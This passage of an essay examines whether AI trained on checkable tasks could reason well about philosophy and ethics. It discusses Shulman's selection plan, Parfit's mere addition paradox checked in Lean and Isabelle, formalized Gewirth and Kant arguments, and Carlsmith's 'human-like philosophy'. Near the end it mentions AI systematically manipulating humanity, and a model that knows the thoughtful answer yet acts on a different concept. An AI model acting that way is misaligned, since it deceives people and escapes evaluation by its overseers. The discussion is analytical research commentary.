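The analogy with human evolution supports the possibility of transfer better than it supports any particular training plan. Humans evolved while dealing with food, weather, illness and one another, which is far more varied than training on logic puzzles. People also learn philosophy from teachers, books and critics. A language model is trained on many of the same books before any reward training begins, so if it turns out to be good at philosophy, that may be due more to the books than to the rewards.

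Bentham's Bulldog also cautions that reasoning might make a set of beliefs more coherent without making them true. Someone who starts from the premise that only their own pleasure matters can remove every contradiction from their views and still be wrong. This is a serious problem for the checks discussed so far, because most of them test how claims fit together. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the claim that fish feel pain, and 0.8 to the claim that they feel pain and their pain matters morally, passes the ACCoRD test. So does a model that assigns 0.1 and 0.05. Training for consistency does not push either model's probabilities towards the other's.

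For these reasons, Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether general superintelligence would bring exceptional philosophical ability, and gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, by whatever method.

### Choosing methods by their record

The post also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that would use checkable questions to select a way of reasoning instead of hoping that skill spreads by itself. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", a set of policies for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in these respects:

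- how much weight to give intuitions, and whether to trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles
- how to rank the virtues of a theory, such as simplicity and fit with the data
- how to extend lessons from observable matters to unobservable ones.

The developers would then test each AI on questions whose answers they can verify, in fields such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. They would put the unverifiable questions to the AIs that did best. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan.

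The plan is attractive because it resembles how people choose whom to trust. If a doctor has been right about many illnesses that later tests confirmed, a patient has some reason to believe her about one that no test can confirm. But this inference works because the illnesses are similar. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right way to reason may differ between verifiable and unverifiable questions. Success in science may depend mostly on finding the simplest theory that fits the data. An AI that carried this preference into ethics might favour a single principle, such as producing the most happiness, over a list of separate duties. A good record in physics does not settle whether moral truth is simple, which is part of what defenders of these two views dispute.

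Starting intuitions raise a similar difficulty. Two AIs might reason equally well and differ only in whether killing one person to save five seems wrong to them. No forecast or proof would reveal that difference. The post replies that training for superintelligence might also correct faulty intuitions. For example, people often respond to a disaster that kills a million much as they would to one that kills a thousand, because they can't picture the difference, and an AI need not share this bias. Such training would help with errors that also cause wrong answers to verifiable questions, but an intuition about killing one to save five may not affect any of those answers.

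The Sleeping Beauty problem shows how limited a track record can be. Halfers and thirders would make the same verifiable predictions about the experiment. We could still use Shulman's plan to choose between them if the general methods behind their answers performed differently elsewhere. But if the thirder's method produced better weather forecasts, someone would have to decide on other grounds whether skill with weather is evidence about what Beauty should believe.

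Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of the best AIs and trusting them most where they agree. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the AIs had learned from different material, unlike the seven models that all answered one third for Sleeping Beauty. AIs with different constitutions could still share errors learned from the same texts.

Developers could try a small version of the plan with current models. They could write several sets of reasoning instructions, rank them by their results in mathematics and science, and check whether a higher rank predicts better forecasting. They could then compare this ranking with the ranking on LMCA. If the best instructions for mathematics were mediocre for forecasting, where events eventually show which answers were right, there would be little reason to rely on them in ethics, where we may never find out.

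## Choosing premises: what no proof checker decides

Even an AI with an excellent record in mathematics and forecasting, the kind Shulman's plan would select, would have to decide which ethical premises to accept. A proof can show that several attractive premises can't all be true, but not which one is false. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates this well because its logic takes one line, yet philosophers still disagree about its premises.

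### Parfit's three populations

The paradox compares populations by how many people live in them and how well their lives go. Here 100 stands for an excellent life and anything just above 0 for a life barely worth living.

| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 people at 100 and 100 others at 10 | 11,000 | 55 |
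| B | 200 people at 60 | 12,000 | 60 |

The argument has three premises:

- Addition: A+ is not worse than A. It contains the same excellent lives, and the extra people have lives worth living and harm nobody.
- Levelling: B is better than A+. Both have 200 people, but B has more welfare and shares it equally.
- Transitivity: if one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

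Suppose A is better than B. Since B is better than A+, transitivity implies that A is better than A+, which contradicts the addition premise. So B is not worse than A. Lean accepts the proof:

```
example (Pop : Type) (Better : Pop → Pop → Prop) (A Aplus B : Pop)
    (trans : ∀ x y z, Better x y → Better y z → Better x z)
    (addition : ¬ Better A Aplus)
    (levelling : Better B Aplus) :
    ¬ Better A B :=
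  fun h => addition (trans A B Aplus h levelling)
```

The same steps can be repeated from B by adding 200 people at 6 and then leveling everyone to 36, which is above the new average of 33. Each round doubles the population and multiplies everyone's welfare by 0.6. After ten rounds there are 102,400 people with a welfare of about 0.6. This leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any large population of people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, although its members have lives barely worth living.

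The rounds can be joined together if "not worse than" means "at least as good as" and that relation is transitive. Each round is then an improvement, and the final population is better than A. This further premise is easy to miss. If some populations can't be ranked against each other, B might be not worse than A, and the next population not worse than B, while A is still better than the third.

One large step avoids this extra premise. If we add a million people at 0.5 to A and then level everyone to 0.6, again above the average, the same one-line proof shows that the result is not worse than A. But the levelling premise now covers a change in which 100 people fall from 100 to 0.6 so that the million others can each gain 0.1, and fewer readers will accept the premise in that case.

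### Four ways out

Many people are sure that A is better than B, since otherwise they seem to be on the way to the repugnant conclusion. Lean's proof shows that this claim and the three premises can't all be true. A model finder can show that any three of the four are consistent:

| Claim given up | Ranking that satisfies the other three | A view that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | B, then A+, then A | Rank by total welfare |
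| Addition | A, then B, then A+ | Rank by average welfare |
| Levelling | A and A+ equal, then B | Rank by the best life in the population |
| Transitivity | A above B, B above A+, A and A+ equal | Reject transitivity, as the philosopher Larry Temkin suggests |

A reward for finding the contradiction or restoring consistency gives full marks to all four, although they are very different moral views and each has consequences that most people dislike. If we rank by average welfare, adding one miserable person at −10 to A is better than adding 100 people at 10, because the averages are 98.9 and 55. If we rank by the best life, it makes no difference how badly everyone else lives.

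*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that any total ordering of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One is the repugnant conclusion. Another is that some population is better than an equally large one despite having less welfare, less equally shared. Anyone who accepts the theorem must either accept at least one of the six conclusions or give up ranking all populations in a single order.

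### Keeping part of transitivity

Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used Isabelle to look for a milder solution. They treat each population as a description that can be true at several possible worlds, and rank the worlds. "A+ is at least as good as A" then means that, given a choice between the two, A+ is permissible. Sledgehammer proved that, if the ranking is transitive, the addition and levelling premises conflict with A being better than B. Without transitivity, Nitpick found a model with three worlds in which all three claims hold.

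They then tried weaker conditions. One forbids only cycles, in which each world is better than the next and the last is better than the first. Another, quasi-transitivity, requires "better than", but not "equally good", to be transitive. Nitpick found models for both, so a person might escape the paradox without giving up transitivity entirely. A third condition, the interval order, still produced a contradiction.

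The result for quasi-transitivity is surprising, because the one-line proof uses only the transitivity of "better than". Quasi-transitivity avoids the contradiction because a population can correspond to several worlds. If each population is a single world, the one-line proof applies and the contradiction returns. The result also depends on what counts as a best world. Parent and Benzmüller say in their summary that quasi-transitivity avoids the contradiction on every definition they tried, but their table shows it failing to do so for any finite set of worlds if "best" means that no other world is better. To rely on this result, a philosopher would have to defend both the assumption that a population can correspond to several worlds and the definition of "best". Parent and Benzmüller explicitly leave the verdict on the paradox to ethics.

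### A right to freedom, proved in Isabelle

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to start from something that nobody who acts can deny. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

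Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, proved in Isabelle that the conclusion follows once they had added axioms for the concepts involved. Nitpick confirmed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with one individual and two worlds. These are the main assumptions they entered by hand:

- Anyone who acts for a purpose regards it as good, and also regards as good whatever they need for it.
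- If something is possible, it ought to come about on the condition that an agent necessarily regards it as good.
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is impossible.
- Having a right to something means that nobody ought to interfere with it.

Most of the argument's moral content comes from the second assumption, which turns what I regard as good into something that ought to happen, where the "ought" applies to others as well as to me. An egoist could agree that she has reason to protect her own freedom but deny that anyone else has to respect it. She would reject this assumption, and the proof gives her no reason to accept it.

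The axiom about interference is also stronger than it looks, because it implies that if an illness makes my well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with it. Gewirth had not stated the axioms about goodness and interference in the form the proof needed, nor the claim that whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible. Now that the formal work has made these premises explicit, a critic can attack them one at a time. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they did not set out to defend Gewirth's theory.

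### Kant's universal law as an axiom

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) entered the moral principle itself by hand. It is Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on a maxim that you could also will as a universal law. Singh represents a maxim as a circumstance, an act and a goal, and follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which a maxim is wrong if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on it. On this reading, falsely promising to repay a loan is wrong because if everyone short of cash did it, nobody would lend.

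Singh added this principle to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle and found that the result was inconsistent if the principle covered every maxim. The inconsistency came from maxims such as, "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast." Singh restored consistency by excluding maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal. Singh had not found this restriction in the philosophical literature, so the work in Isabelle added something to the theory.

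Isabelle then proved that lying is wrong and joking is permissible. The proof about lying assumes that a lie succeeds only if someone believes it, and that nobody would believe a statement if everyone lied about it. A joke can succeed without anyone believing it. Isabelle also proved that you may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argues that the murderer would believe the lie even if everyone told it, because he hides his intentions and doesn't realize that you know them. Singh entered assumptions about belief to capture this argument, but a note in the proof says that Isabelle didn't need them. The proof therefore supports Korsgaard's verdict without checking her reasons.

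The result also depends on how someone describes the maxim. Suppose a man called John Doe adopts the maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money." His maxim passes the test, because a few lying John Does would not destroy trust. Critics of Kant have worried that "When I am a man, I will marry a man" fails, since humanity would die out if every man did so. Kantians reply that the relevant circumstance is loving the man. Isabelle can evaluate either description, but a person has to decide which circumstances matter morally, and in these cases that decision determines the result.

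*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) gives a newer logic for the same principle, with proofs on paper. One concerns Karli, who plans to murder a rival candidate so that she can get a job and keep it. If everyone with that goal did the same, someone would murder Karli, so her plan would fail. The proof assumes that another person wants the job ahead of her, which Olson defends because Karli can never be sure nobody does. Without that premise the proof fails, and Olson's rule permits any maxim that leads to no contradiction. Few people think that whether murder is wrong depends on who else wants the job. Olson also concedes that the plan might pass if someone described the murder as destroying a collection of cells, and that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

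### Experts who share the proofs

Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty leave the same kind of choice. Bourget and Chalmers summarize the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including these two, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Newcomb's problem divides people who agree about other things, according to a reader's tally in the discussion of *2020 philpapers survey results*. Among respondents who favoured virtue ethics, 112 chose one box and 100 chose two. Among those who favoured communitarianism in politics, the figures were 84 and 67.

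The reader chose these groups because one-boxing was at least as common as two-boxing in them, so they don't represent the profession. They still show that at least 100 philosophers hold each view. Some of these philosophers may never have done the EDT and CDT calculations, but the specialists on both sides accept the same arithmetic and disagree about which probability to use.

Halfers and thirders can likewise agree that Elga's argument about Sleeping Beauty is valid and still dispute a premise. Using the most popular answer as the answer key would teach a model to predict philosophers' opinions, and a future survey might reverse that answer. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* also includes the question of whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they can, a single answer key would sometimes penalize a reasonable view.

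### What a proof can do for a premise

One could object that this understates the value of formal work, because people rarely judge a premise well until they know what it implies. Formalizing Gewirth's argument brought out its assumptions. Proofs can also reveal a premise's unwelcome consequences. Scott's axioms, for example, imply modal collapse, which means that nothing could have been different.

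A correct proof can also save people from needlessly giving up a premise because of a false theorem. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) points out that counterexamples disproved several published impossibility claims, including Arrow's own first statement of the theorem. Researchers have since checked proofs of the corrected theorem in the proof assistants Isabelle and Mizar.

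The proof that the four claims about Parfit's populations can't all be true could require a large change in someone's confidence. Since at least one claim is false, her probabilities for the four should add up to no more than 3. If she is 90% confident of each, her total is 3.6 and she must lower it by at least 0.6. If she is 95% sure of addition, levelling and transitivity, she can be at most 15% sure that A is better than B.

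But another person can be 95% sure of each of levelling, transitivity and the claim that A is better than B, and conclude that addition is probably false. A third can lower their confidence in all four claims to 75%. A program can check that each person's four probabilities add up to no more than 3, and it would give all three people the same score.

A proof checker also cannot decide how much a counterintuitive consequence counts against a view. The repugnant conclusion counts against ranking by total welfare only if it is unacceptable, and some defenders of that ranking reply that our intuitions are unreliable for very large numbers. Whether they are right is another question about premises. A trainer could reward a model for deriving, from a given view, any consequence on a list of things most people reject. This would be a useful exercise, but people would have to write the list and decide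 how much each item should count. They could not avoid this weighing, because Arrhenius's theorem shows that every total ordering has at least one of the six counterintuitive consequences.

### The work that remains

A reader who compares only populations A and B can prefer A and stop there. Parfit's intermediate population, A+, makes that preference a problem, but someone had to think of A+ before there was anything to prove. A program can generate thousands of populations and test them against stated principles, but it needs some other standard to identify which one will make a philosopher reconsider.

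Other test cases need a judgement that no definition supplies. Suppose knowledge is defined as justified true belief, and a woman reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, and she has good reason to trust the clock. Once someone has described the case in terms of justification, truth and belief, a program can confirm that it meets the definition. The case refutes the definition only if she doesn't know the time, and readers have to judge that for themselves.

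New concepts and distinctions also change which options are available. The suggestion that two populations might be neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, allows a reply to the step-by-step argument that isn't in the table of four ways out. Once someone has proposed it, a prover can derive its consequences, but it can't determine whether the idea describes something real about value or is only a convenient way to avoid an unwelcome result.

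A philosopher also has to judge which questions matter. A prover could be run on any of the 960 possible versions of Scott's argument, but few of them would interest anyone. In population ethics, it may be more useful to ask whether we should trust our intuitions about huge numbers at all than to look for another way to weaken transitivity.

Philosophers usually reconcile these judgements through reflective equilibrium, which Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes as moving back and forth between intuitions about cases and a general theory. Intuitions carry some weight, but a person can discard one that conflicts with an otherwise convincing theory. The theory's simplicity and the appeal of its principles also count. In Parfit's case, one person might keep the addition premise because it seems obvious and accept the repugnant conclusion, while another might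 infer from that conclusion that something went wrong. Both can end with a consistent view, and Carlsmith accepts that philosophers may differ about which consistent view to endorse.

### Carlsmith's human-like philosophy

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity, thinks that AI systems will have to do this kind of reasoning themselves. People learn words such as "honest" and "harmful" from familiar cases, and philosophy helps them decide how to apply those words to unfamiliar ones, which advanced AI will often face. Carlsmith uses the term "human-like philosophy" for extending our concepts in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, to avoid assuming that there is one correct method. For example, the question of whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable may have no answer that every rational being would reach, but people can still care a great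 deal about how an AI decides.

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a case with very high stakes. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems ended up systematically manipulating humanity. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is less clear when emotional rhetoric is. An AI that can predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser would face this question constantly. It could not always settle the question by asking the person, because if it knows that one way of explaining the situation will lead her to say yes and another will lead her to say no, choosing how to ask raises the same question.

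He doesn't think that AI safety requires solving philosophy first. An AI doesn't need a subtle theory to recognize that killing everyone or lying about its motives is unacceptable. Many philosophical mistakes are also survivable, and when an AI is unsure, it can often ask people.

He distinguishes the ability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to acquire the ability by default, though perhaps later than we would like, and worries more about the disposition. A model could know exactly how thoughtful people would extend the concept of manipulation to new cases and still act on a different concept. A test that scores only whether the model can give the thoughtful answer would miss this.

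Philosophy may also be unusually hard to evaluate. Forecasters can practise on events that will happen next month, and engineers can test a safety argument on a system where failure would do little damage, but no later event shows who was right about ethics. Philosophers may reach a new consensus that is no closer to the truth than the old one. Carlsmith therefore suggests collecting examples of excellent human reasoning, especially by people who have to apply a principle to a new situation as it arises, and having the best human judges evaluate what models write. He also recommends training in related skills, and mentions logic and mathematics first.
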